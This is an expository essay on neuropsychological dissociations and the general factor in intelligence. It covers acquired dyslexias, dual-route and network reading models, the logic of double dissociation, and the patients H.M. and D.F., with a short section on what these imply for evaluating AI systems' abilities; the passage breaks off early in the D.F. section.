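# Neuropsychological dissociations, savant abilities and the idea of a single human competence

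## Why skills are expected to come together, and what a dissociation is

Neuropsychology studies how brain injury and disease change what people can do. Much of its evidence comes from people who have lost one skill but kept another that normally goes with it, which researchers call a dissociation. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, works mostly with healthy people. Its best-known finding, by contrast, is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. Both findings affect how much anyone can infer about a human or artificial mind from its success or failure at a single task.

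Reading aloud, for example, involves two skills that most literate adults use without telling them apart. Readers can't work out how to say "yacht" from its letters, so they need to have met the word before. No reader remembers the invented word "sploice", so the only way to say it is to turn its letters into sounds by rule. The brain-imaging study *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading* uses both words to illustrate the difference.

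In *Phonological dyslexia without phonological impairment?*, Caccappolo-van Vliet, Miozzo and Stern tested RG, a woman with probable Alzheimer's disease, at length. She scored about as well as healthy people on standardised tests of word reading but was severely impaired at reading invented words. She could still produce a rhyme for a word and identify its separate sounds. *Phonological Dyslexia*, a paper in Psychological Science, reports the same pattern in two people with Alzheimer's disease, who read even oddly spelled words such as "sew" with high accuracy.

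The question of whether RG could read has no good answer as it stands, because "being able to read" covers at least two abilities and she had kept one of them. She could presumably have read most of a newspaper, but not a new brand name in the advertisements.

Most people would have guessed wrong about her, but reasonably, because they would have relied on the bundle assumption, the expectation that someone who has one human skill also has the others that usually go with it. Employers rely on it when they set a candidate one hard problem and hire on the result. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports a version of it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says we are entitled to assume that a person who manages one intellectually demanding task can manage many others, but not to assume the same of a machine that manages that task.

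### The fact behind the expectation

The assumption that skills come together rests on evidence as well as habit. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman collected the examination results of boys at a preparatory school and adjusted them for age. He added two measures from outside the usual curriculum, the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear and the school's ranking of him in music. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other.

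| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Some of the details are odd. For instance, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics than with telling two tones apart.

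Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on one common function. The statistical descendant of that idea is the general factor, or *g*, which summarises what a set of positively correlated tests share. He also made a bolder claim, that what the senses have in common is the same as what the school subjects have in common. He reached it by dividing an observed correlation by a term for measurement error. In his village-school data this gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or slightly more than 1. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the figures that went into the calculation must have been noisy. The samples were also tiny. He based his main figures for pitch and music on only the twenty-two preparatory-school boys who were taking music lessons. In a sample of that size, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true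 value anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

Later evidence for the positive manifold is much stronger than these first data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that researchers have found the pattern again across many test batteries and populations, and that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. If a battery has *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.4 give 46%, so moderate correlations are enough to produce a general factor of this size. Roughly half of the variance still lies outside it, and comes from measurement error and from people being better at some things than at others.

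Krakauer also separates two meanings of *g* that people tend to confuse. One is the statistical summary, which hardly anyone disputes. The other is a single cause inside the head that makes the tests correlate, and rival explanations account for the correlations without it.

A correlation between two abilities leaves room for exceptions. Spearman mentions in a footnote that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually", and adds that a correlation predicts how many such cases there will be. In his data, music and mathematics correlated at 0.51. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about one in eight boys who are two standard deviations above average in music will be below average in mathematics, even if nothing is wrong with any of them.

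### Dissociations, modules and competence

RG's case is a single dissociation, which is more than an uneven profile of that kind. In a single dissociation, a person is impaired on one task and normal, or much less impaired, on another. The gap must be large because a patient can score just below the normal range on one test and just inside it on another while doing almost equally well on both. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, a philosopher's study of how neuropsychologists argue, reports that one remedy is to require the difference between the patient's two scores to be statistically significant itself.

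A well-known weakness of single dissociations is that one task may simply be harder than the other. Davies borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. The patient's reading has got worse, and rare words were lost first because they are harder to read. The difference does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

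Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which two people show opposite single dissociations on the same two tasks. RG's counterpart would be someone who can sound out "sploice" but stumbles over "yacht". People with surface dyslexia come close to this description. *Surface dyslexia*, by Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues, describes two people who were more likely to misread irregular words than regular ones. They often pronounced the irregular words exactly as the rules would dictate, reading "broad" as "brode" and "steak" as "steek". If such a patient still reads invented words normally, neither task can be harder for everyone. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, also required the two patients to have damage in different parts of the brain. Cognitive neuropsychologists have since dropped that condition because they are more interested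 in the parts of the mind than in where those parts are located in the brain.

The usual explanation for such a pair of patients is that they have damage to different modules. A module, in this loose sense, is a part of a system that does one kind of work and can fail while other parts go on working. Davies gives the example of a stereo system built from separate units, in which the radio still plays when the turntable breaks. The philosopher Peter Carruthers recommends starting from a similarly loose definition. Jerry Fodor's is stricter, and his 1983 book listed nine marks of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) treats one of them, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated system cannot use information from the rest of the mind, which would explain why two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after the viewer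 has measured them. Fodor's list also includes breaking down in a characteristic and specific way. A system can do that without being encapsulated, and dissociations are evidence only of the breakdown.

An ability is something a person can do, while a module, on the view at issue here, is part of the machinery that makes it possible. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, points out that he can play chess, balance a chequebook and book flights online, and that no theorist would give him a separate mental faculty for each. A few modules can produce a great many abilities by working in different combinations.

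The distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in 1965, applies to every test result, human or machine. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does under particular test conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes competence as internal knowledge and performance as observable behaviour. A student who knows her French verbs may go blank in the oral examination, and one who has memorised the answer sheet may pass without knowing them. Dissociations are in the first instance facts about performance. RG's trouble with invented words might mean that she had lost the rules linking letters to sounds, or that she still had them but something about the task kept her from using them. Only further tests could show which. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*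 (Firestone, 2020) raises the same problem for AI systems, which come close to human accuracy on many tasks but then fail in ways no person would. Some of those failures may reveal a missing capacity, while others may be superficial.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

With these terms in place, it becomes possible to pull apart three claims that discussions of intelligence often run together:

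1. Abilities correlate across people.
2. Abilities rest on separable mechanisms.
3. A mind could have one ability without the other.

People who accept the first often doubt the other two because of it. They reason that if good readers tend to be good at arithmetic, a single ability must underlie both skills, so nobody could have one without the other.

Cars are a good test of this reasoning because everyone agrees that they consist of parts. Suppose an inspector scores ten parts of every car in a city, such as the brakes, headlights, wipers and heater, and that the condition of each part depends half on how well the owner looks after the car and half on luck peculiar to that part. The scores for any two parts will then correlate at 0.5 across the city's cars, since the owner's care affects both. By the formula given above, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 of the variance,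 or 55%, which is within the range that psychologists find for people.

So the cars have a positive manifold and a strong general factor, even though each car has ten separate parts and a stone through the headlights doesn't affect the brakes. The general factor describes differences between cars and is not a component of any of them.

The example shows that we cannot infer a single indivisible ability from correlated abilities. It does not show that real minds are like the one in the example, because a general factor of 55% could equally come from a single resource that every test uses, and test scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

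Either of the second and third claims can also be true without the other. Shallice's patient can read common words but not rare ones, even though reading both probably depends on the same mechanism, so the third claim can be true when the second is false. Conversely, two mental mechanisms might be separate while one ability still needs the other, just as a car's fuel pump and engine are separate parts but the car can't drive without the pump.

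The word "could" in the third claim is also ambiguous, because keeping an ability is different from acquiring it. RG had presumably learned to read in the ordinary way, with both abilities, and then lost one. The case shows that a mind can keep word reading without the ability to read invented words, but not that anyone could have acquired word reading without that ability. For a system that never had a human childhood, the question of acquisition is more important.

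### From human dissociations to AI systems

AI systems have made this old subject topical. They do some things far better than most people and fail at others that people find easy, and observers disagree about what the failures mean. The argument from the human cases runs as follows:

1. Human skills can come apart. Some people have one skill at a normal level and lack another that usually goes with it.
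2. So the bundle is an idealisation even for humans. It describes a tendency in a population, and individuals depart from it.
3. Whatever reliability the bundle has, we know of it from studying people, and an AI system is not a member of the population studied.
4. So an AI system's failure at one task is weak evidence about its ability at another, when the only reason for linking the two tasks is that they go together in people.

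The first premise is the safest, but how much it supports depends on how clean the dissociations are and whether they appear only after damage.

Skills go together fairly loosely even in healthy people, so the exceptions are not limited to a handful of patients. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and their scores are normally distributed, someone who is below average on the first has a two-in-three chance of being below average on the second, compared with one in two if the tests were unrelated. The first score is useful evidence about the second, but far from conclusive. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner describes a related bias he calls anthropofabulation, which is scoring a nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of what humans can do. A critic who faults a machine for an uneven profile because a person would be competent at everything may be comparing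 it with someone who doesn't exist.

The conclusion depends most on the third premise and would not follow without it. Human patients show that abilities need not be connected, but they cannot show by themselves that a machine's abilities are loosely connected. If, as the premise implies, an AI system's failure at one task is weak evidence about its ability at another, then so is its success, which was Brooks's point.

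Direct evidence on how AI abilities correlate seems at first to go against the conclusion. Krakauer treated 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers and standard AI benchmarks as the tests. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, every pair correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.82, higher than the average in Spearman's table. These results suggest that a model that did poorly on one benchmark would probably do poorly on the others.

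Much of that correlation may arise because models improved over time. Early models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, as Krakauer notes, so scores on any two benchmarks would rise together even if the abilities behind them were unrelated. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate for the same reason among children aged five to fifteen. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, the average correlation was only 0.43, but that figure comes from four models, which is too few to support any conclusion.

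## Reading after brain injury and the logic of double dissociation

Researchers have built more detailed computer models of normal and damaged performance for reading aloud than for any other skill, so reading aloud is a good test of how much a double dissociation can prove. The evidence comes from people who read normally before their brain injuries. Some have surface dyslexia, the trouble with irregular words described above, and others have phonological dyslexia, RG's trouble with invented words.

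### The patients

KT, a patient whom Rosaleen McCarthy and Elizabeth Warrington described in 1986, had severe and unusually pure surface dyslexia. KT correctly read every invented word in the test and 89% of uncommon regular words, but only 47% of common irregular words and 26% of uncommon ones. WB, whom Elaine Funnell described in 1983, had the opposite pattern, reading most real words but none of the invented ones.

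Surface dyslexia takes a different form in Italian, where spelling nearly always indicates a word's sounds but not always which syllable to stress. The two patients in *Stress Assignment Errors in Surface Dyslexia* stressed the wrong syllable.

A low score on invented words might have a simpler cause, such as trouble seeing unfamiliar strings of letters or saying unfamiliar sounds. Beauvois and colleagues checked for this in a patient they described in 1979. According to *Is Developmental Dyslexia Due to a Visual and Not a Phonological Impairment?*, he could identify the letters in invented words, compare two invented words by eye, and repeat speech, but he could not convert the letters to sounds. *Toward an Executive Origin for Acquired Phonological Dyslexia* (Auclair-Ouellet, Fossard and colleagues, 2013) describes a narrower problem in FG, a 74-year-old man whose specific difficulty was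 with rules that depend on neighbouring letters, like the one that makes a "c" hard in "cat" and soft in "city".

### Two routes from print to speech

The dual-route model is the best-known explanation of these patients. It describes reading aloud as follows:

1. The reader identifies the letters.
2. On the lexical route, the letters activate an entry in a mental store of known spellings. That entry activates the matching entry in a store of known pronunciations, either directly or by way of the word's meaning.
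3. On the non-lexical route, the reader divides the letters into graphemes, which are letters or groups of letters that stand for one sound, such as "th". Rules then turn each grapheme into its sound.
4. Both routes feed a common system that assembles the sounds for speech.

Davies illustrates the model with "mint", "pint" and the invented word "slint". The model implies a different pattern of errors for each kind of damage:

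| | mint | pint | slint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes work | correct | correct | correct |
| Lexical route lost | correct | rhymes with "mint" | correct |
| Non-lexical route lost | correct | correct | no pronunciation |

The middle row of results is surface dyslexia and the bottom row is phonological dyslexia.

The model also implies that damage to the store of pronunciations should affect picture naming as well as reading, because people use the store for both. Gvion and Friedmann (2016), in *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia*, tested sixteen Hebrew speakers who had trouble finding words because of a deficit in this store, eight of them after brain damage. As expected, they also had surface dyslexia.

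The psychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues later turned the diagram into a working program, the dual-route cascaded model. By changing its settings, they reproduced the reading scores of patients with each disorder. They could just as easily produce a reader who misreads every irregular word and gets everything else right, which no patient has ever done. Coltheart argues that this doesn't count against the model, because whether an injury can destroy one route and spare the other depends on where the routes are in the brain, which the model doesn't describe.

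The original argument for two routes, which did not need evidence from patients, was that no single mechanism could learn both the exceptions, such as "have", and the rules that a reader needs for an invented word such as "rafe". Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland challenged this in 1989 with a single artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. It learned more than 97% of its 2,897 words but read invented words worse than people do. In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) gave a similar network a better way of representing letters and sounds. One version mispronounced only seven of the roughly 3,000 words it had trained on. It also gave acceptable pronunciations for 42 of 43 invented words in one list and 68 of 76 in another, about as many as human readers do.

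Healthy reading does not require separate mechanisms for words and for rules, so any good argument for two routes has to come from studying patients with brain injuries.

### What a crossover rules out

Suppose that all reading draws on one shared resource, and that brain injury leaves people with different amounts of it. A patient with 75% left might read 75% of irregular words and 98% of invented ones. A patient with 30% left might read 30% of irregular words but only 10% of invented ones, because performance on invented words holds up well at first and then collapses as the resource shrinks. The first patient reads invented words better than irregular ones and the second does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation, even though the first patient is better at both tasks. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) use curves of this shape in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological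 Research* to show how easily such results mislead.

The useful comparison is therefore between the patients, one task at a time. Imagine these two instead:

| | Irregular words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90% | 20% |
| Patient B | 30% | 85% |

If a single resource *r* determines both scores, and having more of it never lowers either one, these results are impossible, whatever the shape of the curves relating *r* to each score. A reads more irregular words than B, so A must have more of *r*. A should then read at least as many invented words as B, but A reads far fewer. Davies, following Shallice, concludes that this crossover in scores matters more for excluding a single resource than whether each patient's better score is normal.

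The derivation assumes that more of the resource never makes anyone worse. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in 1988 that a single process could help one task while harming the other, so two patients who differed only in that process could still show a double dissociation. An injury that weakened the pull of familiar words, for instance, might make invented words easier to read. Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a "reversed association", which requires at least three patients. For example, a third patient, C, might read 20% of irregular words and 15% of invented ones. Both scores rise from C to B, but from B to A one rises and the other falls. No single quantity can produce that pattern if its effect on each task always runs in the same direction.

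The derivation uses the same two curves for both patients, which assumes that they were identical readers before they fell ill. This second assumption is harder to defend. Suppose that A used to read 98% of irregular words and 80% of invented ones, that the reverse was true of B, and that an injury to one shared resource halved every score. A now scores 49% and 40%, and B scores 40% and 49%. Their scores cross over although both patients suffered the same damage. Such differences before injury are realistic. Skilled adults vary a good deal in how they read invented words, which is the subject of *Why is nonword reading so variable in adult skilled readers?*, and researchers disagree about which pronunciations to mark as correct.

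In this example the crossover is small because the original difference was small. To explain WB the same way, we would have to suppose that he could hardly read invented words before his injury, which would be very odd in a literate adult. But people with equal scores before an injury may still read in different ways. Two people might both read every irregular word correctly even though one relies much more heavily on the words' meanings, and only an injury would reveal the difference.

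Cognitive neuropsychologists assume that all normal minds share the same architecture, but as Davies explains, this allows for differences in how well each component works. The derivation needs more than a shared architecture.

### How large a gap has to be

Two patients' scores can also show opposite patterns by chance. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray therefore proposed statistical criteria in 2003 for comparing a single patient with a group of healthy people. A patient shows a *classical* dissociation if one score is significantly below the healthy group's, the other is not, and the gap between the two standardised scores is significantly larger than the gaps in the group. In a *strong* dissociation, both scores are significantly low, but the gap is still abnormally large.

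The tests also allow for healthy comparison groups being often very small. For a group of *n* people, the researcher divides the patient's distance from the group's average, in standard deviations, by √(1 + 1/*n*) and looks up the result in the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. If a patient scores two standard deviations below the average of a very large group, only about 2% of healthy people would do as badly. With five people in the group, the same score gives a figure of about 7%, and the patient no longer counts as impaired by the usual 5% standard.

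A gap between two scores is more surprising when the tasks are closely related. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and they correlate at *r*, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2*r*). Nearly half of all people have a gap of at least 1 when the tasks are unrelated, but fewer than 8% do when the correlation is 0.84.

Bates and colleagues found a correlation of exactly that size between naming objects and naming actions. Staff at a hospital in Rome had tested their 157 patients for suspected aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. No patient scored a full standard deviation above average on one task and a full standard deviation below it on the other, although the researchers would have expected nine or ten to do so if the two scores had been unrelated.

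Their comparison with another group of patients is more awkward for neuropsychologists. Many researchers expect nouns and verbs to dissociate and have theories about why. Nobody has much of a theory about why two tests for neglect, a failure to notice one side of space, should give different results. Yet 27% of the patients who took two such tests were above average on one and below average on the other, compared with 13% for objects and actions. The neglect tests correlated at only 0.60, so more of these split scores are to be expected. An unreliable test will also correlate weakly with every other test, so it will produce many meaningless dissociations.

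### From a crossover to separate modules

If a crossover survives all these checks, one shared resource cannot explain it, and the damage must vary in more than one way. Many neuropsychologists have gone further and inferred that each task has its own module.

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives a counterexample. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. Almost the whole digestive system handles both foods, and the difference may lie in some small chemical step near the end, so nobody concludes that people digest them with different systems.

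He also describes a double dissociation that needs no specialised component of any size. People normally write on a blackboard and pick fruit standing up, using their better hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the other one but can't write with it. Someone who injures a leg can write sitting on a chair but can't reach the fruit. The two tasks dissociate because they have different back-up methods.

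These examples are analogies, but Chater and Ganis, in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, damaged an actual design, a simple electronic memory circuit of a kind used in computers. It does two jobs. In one mode it repeats each letter in a stream of *a*s and *b*s as the letter arrives. In the other it holds on to whichever letter was present when the mode changed, and ignores the rest. Chater and Ganis worked out what would happen if they cut each wire or broke each component:

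| Effect of the damage | Number of lesions |
|---|---|
| Only repeating lost | 5 |
| Only holding lost | 9 |
| Both lost | 16 |

The circuit has seven logic gates, with no separate parts for repeating and holding. Roughly speaking, half of it lets signals in and the other half stores the latest one, and both repeating and holding need both halves. A neuropsychologist who knew only these results would naturally draw one box for repeating, another for holding, and perhaps a third that chooses between them. The reasoning about resources fails here because a gate doesn't simply have more or less capacity. It can break in several ways, and two equally severe faults may have quite different effects.

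Artificial neural networks are a little closer to brains than a seven-gate circuit is, because they learn their tasks and spread the work over many units. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with eight inputs, sixteen units in the middle and eight outputs to copy strings of eight binary digits. The exceptions were 32 of the 256 possible strings, for which it had to flip the last three digits. When they damaged the trained network by removing one connection, it made errors on 50% of the exceptions and 0.4% of the ordinary strings. Removing another caused errors on 41.5% of the ordinary strings and none of the exceptions.

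So one small network, trained as a whole, produced a double dissociation between a rule and its exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater were rightly cautious about this result, because their networks were so small that a single connection could matter a great deal, which is unlikely in a brain. When they applied more global damage by scaling down all the connections, the networks got worse at the exceptions but kept the rule, and they never saw the reverse. They also found that further training after the damage could create, remove or reverse a dissociation. Patients recover and relearn too, often for months before anyone tests them. For this reason, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained a damaged copy of the 1996 reading network in *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, to see whether recovery could help explain why surface dyslexia impairs the reading of rare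 irregular words so severely.

David Plaut's 1995 network is a better challenge to the inference because it reproduced a dissociation found in real patients. Some people with brain damage read concrete words such as "chair" much better than abstract ones such as "truth", and Warrington described a patient with the reverse pattern. Plaut's network reads both kinds of word by way of meaning, using the same two sets of connections. The first set produces an initial estimate of a word's meaning, and the second, the clean-up connections, corrects it. Davies reports that removing 20% of the first set severely damaged the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections did more harm to concrete words, which have richer meanings and had come to depend more on the clean-up.

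In each of these systems, the two patterns come from damage to different parts, but that does not mean the damaged part exists to do the task that was lost. The clean-up connections, for example, are not a module for concrete words.

The network account of KT and WB has the same character. Plaut, McClelland and colleagues also propose two routes, one of which runs through meaning, but their direct pathway from letters to sounds handles both irregular and invented words. If a reader gets enough help from meaning, the direct pathway never has to master all the irregular words, and its weakness shows only when that help is gone. How badly an injury affects someone's reading then depends on how much that person relied on each pathway beforehand. Coltheart objects that this is circular, since the only evidence for a patient's earlier reliance on each pathway is usually the pattern that the theory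 is meant to explain. The objection seems fair, though researchers could avoid the circularity if they could measure this reliance in healthy readers and then follow them into illness.

### In defence of the method

Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise without separate modules but denies that this discredits cognitive neuropsychology. He argues that no science can deduce its theories from its data, and that hardly any neuropsychologist ever claimed to. They infer the best explanation, which need not be the only one. On this view, a double dissociation supports the existence of two routes to the extent that it would be more probable with two routes than with one.

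He works through an invented example. Suppose that on a one-route theory the chance that two patients doubly dissociate is 0.001. On the two-route theory, the chance is 0.1 if the routes lie in different places in the brain and the injuries do too, zero if the routes lie in different places but the injuries don't, and 0.001 if both routes are spread over the whole brain. If the routes are as likely to be separate as spread out, and the injuries are as likely to be in different places as not, the overall chance on the two-route theory is 0.0255. Finding such a pair of patients then multiplies the odds in favour of two routes by 25.5. Learning that the injuries were in different places raises the multiplier to 50.5.

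Davies made up the inputs, so 25.5 isn't an estimate of anything, but the example shows why evidence about the location of damage, which Teuber had required, still helps. Some evidence of this kind exists for reading. *Testing for the Dual-Route Cascade Reading Model in the Brain* links surface dyslexia to damage low in the left temporal lobe. The 1979 patient who couldn't read invented words had an injury that included the left angular gyrus, which is higher and further back.

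The method also depends on studying patients one at a time, which many scientists find suspect. Alfonso Caramazza argued in 1986 that averaging is worse. If we average patients A and B from the earlier table, we get scores of 60% on irregular words and 52.5% on invented ones. Those scores would suggest a moderate, general reading problem, which neither patient has. Averaging would be legitimate only if every patient had the same damage in all relevant ways, and nobody can know that in advance.

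Coltheart adds a reason to distrust groups of symptoms that occur together. Two unrelated components may be neighbours in the brain, so that most injuries that damage one also damage the other. The pairing would then be evidence about anatomy, not about how reading works. His own approach requires a model of normal reading to explain each patient. It assumes that damage removes or weakens parts of the system and doesn't add new ones.

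Single patients have overturned theories. In the 1960s most researchers believed that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it. Then John Marshall and Freda Newcombe studied GR, an ex-serviceman with a head wound, who read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". He had plainly understood some of each word's meaning without getting any of its sound. When Newcombe first told Marshall about errors of this kind, Marshall said they were impossible.

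H.B. is a more recent example, described by Nickels, Howard and Best (2012) in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*. He was poor at repeating invented words and at picking out the first sound of a word he heard, yet he read invented words with normal speed and accuracy. A popular theory holds that phonological dyslexia comes from a general difficulty with speech sounds, and the two problems usually occur together. Davies wrote in a 2010 footnote that nobody had then found a patient with the general difficulty who could still read invented words. RG, the woman with probable Alzheimer's disease, had the opposite pattern to H.B., so the two patients form a double dissociation between phonological dyslexia and the difficulty that is supposed to cause it.

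### Patients chosen because they are striking

Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single network to produce plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest standard, 126 copies kept the regular past tenses and lost the irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. The chance that two copies drawn at random form a double dissociation is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. Davies treats a probability like this as possible support for a two-route theory.

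But neuropsychologists study patients they notice are unusual, rather than a random sample. They test one for months and publish the result, and other researchers then pair the case with its opposite from another clinic or another decade. Anyone who searched all 13,720 networks for a double dissociation would find one. If a long enough search would find one whether reading has one route or two, finding it doesn't support either theory over the other. The relative numbers would be more informative, since 126 to 1 is more lopsided than we would expect if each task had its own route. Published cases can't provide those numbers, because journals rarely publish another case of a familiar pattern.

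Searching many patients for dissociations also turns up false alarms. If 40 patients have no real dissociation and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, two will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. Nickels and colleagues therefore want dissociations to be robust and repeatable, so that researchers can rule out a bad day or an unusual strategy. Retesting removes most false alarms, but not real differences that existed before the injury.

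Larger studies can have their own selection problem. Nickels and colleagues discuss a study that recruited only people who had trouble reading invented words. Those with worse speech-sound problems read worse, and the researchers concluded that the speech-sound problems were the cause. But their recruitment criterion would have excluded H.B. To test the claim, the researchers needed to recruit people with speech-sound problems, however well they read.

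A patient selected for an unusual pattern of abilities can still refute a claim that the pattern is impossible. WB could read familiar words without being able to sound out new ones, so he refutes the claim that nobody can, however long Funnell had to look for him. Because the refutation holds however rare such patients are, it does not show how often one ability is lost without the other. To find that out, researchers have to test every patient who arrives, as the hospital in Rome did with its suspected aphasia patients.

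## Patients H.M. and D.F.: doing without being able to report

The patients with reading disorders did well on one reading task and badly on another, whereas H.M. and D.F., two of the most studied patients in neuropsychology, did well on a task but badly when researchers asked them about it. H.M. got better at drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, but did not remember having tried it before. D.F. opened her hand to suit the width of a block when she picked it up, but could not say or show how wide the block was. Asking people what they can do may therefore miss some of their abilities.

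### H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old whose epilepsy caused more than fifty major convulsions a year. Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus. The major convulsions then came only once every two or three years. But Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him.

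Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, describe H.M.'s life fourteen years later. He spent his weekdays at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard for display. After six months he could not describe the job, the building or the route he travelled each day. During a hospital stay he rang for the nurse on three nights to ask, with many apologies, where he was. Shadmehr (2013), a neuroscientist who tested him with a robotic arm, recalls that H.M. told him happily about hunting birds as a boy, and repeated the story about five minutes later.

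H.M.'s IQ rose from 104 shortly before the operation to 118 nine years after it, which Milner and colleagues think may be because he had fewer seizures. He scored only 64 on a memory scale where 100 is average, but he did well at a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the rule without warning and the person has to notice. K.M., a patient who had lost the front of both frontal lobes, kept sorting by the old rule but made only one mistake picking out twelve faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier. H.M. did poorly on the faces test, so the two men form a double dissociation.

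H.M.'s amnesia had exceptions. He knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated, and he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow his family moved into five years after the operation. He had walked through those rooms thousands of times, far more practice than he would get in a laboratory.

### Learning without remembering

In 1962 Brenda Milner reported that H.M. could learn mirror tracing. She gave him a star drawn as a double outline and asked him to draw a line between the two edges while he watched the star, the pencil and his hand in a mirror. The task is hard for everyone at first because, as *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* explains, the movements it requires conflict with ones that people have practised all their lives. An error is any point where the pencil crosses an edge.

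St. James reports in *Introduction to Memory* that H.M. attempted the task thirty times over three days. He made roughly thirty errors on the first attempt and only a few on the last, and he kept much of each day's improvement overnight. Yet each day the task was new to him and did not even feel familiar.

Milner had no healthy people to compare H.M. with. Later studies found that he started out worse than healthy people at tasks of this kind but improved steadily from day to day. Macmillan's textbook chart, *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, plots a 1993 experiment in which he traced the star on three successive days and then again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. He still had the skill at the last test.

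In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that amnesia spares more than motor skills. They asked amnesic patients to read aloud groups of three words in mirror writing, a mostly visual task. Over three days the patients got faster at reading new words at about the same rate as healthy people, and they were still fast about three months later. When words were repeated, healthy people read them faster still because they remembered them, while the patients benefited less. Some of the patients did not remember having done the task.

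Cohen and Squire proposed that the patients had lost *declarative* memory but kept *procedural* memory. Declarative memory is what a person can consciously recall, such as what happened yesterday or what a word means. Procedural memory is what lets a person get better at a task with practice. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, add that amnesic patients can also form habits and learn conditioned responses without remembering the training.

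### Had H.M. learned a skill?

Many textbooks draw a stronger moral from H.M., that skill does not depend on knowing facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, think this is a mistake. They point out that the experimenter told H.M. what to do every time he sat down. He forgot the instructions afterwards, but he had them when he needed them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

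1. A skilled person knows how to start. An archer knows that she can begin by fitting an arrow to the bow.
2. H.M. did not keep this knowledge from one day to the next, so he needed fresh instruction.
3. Someone who has a skill does not need that. A tennis match would go badly if one player had to hear each day what a racket is for.
4. So H.M. had not acquired the skill of mirror drawing. He had acquired what they call motor acuity, which is greater smoothness and precision in carrying out an action that someone else had chosen for him.

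They support the second step with a 2010 study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved across days, but only when the experimenters explained each tool again every day.

The objection is right about the whole skill. In 1965 Suzanne Corkin reported another result from H.M. that fits it well. She had him trace a maze by touch with a stylus. He got faster with practice but made just as many wrong turns, so he had learned to handle the stylus but had not learned the route.

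It does not explain H.M.'s improvement at mirror drawing, though. He got instructions on the first day as well as the third, so they cannot be the reason he made so many fewer errors on the third. Something had carried over without his knowing it. Stanley and Krakauer accept this and dispute only whether to call it a skill.

They also argue in their paper that people can know things they cannot put into words. Their example is a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can only demonstrate how he does it. If they are right, H.M.'s silence about what he had learned does not prove that he had learned no facts. His case shows that a person can improve at a task without being able to report what he has learned. Claiming that it also separates skill from knowledge requires a theory of what knowledge is.

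### D.F.

In 1988 carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed a 34-year-old woman, known to researchers as D.F., while she was showering. It starved her brain of oxygen and left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise things by their shape. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) report in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that she could still see colours and textures but could not tell a square block from an oblong one.

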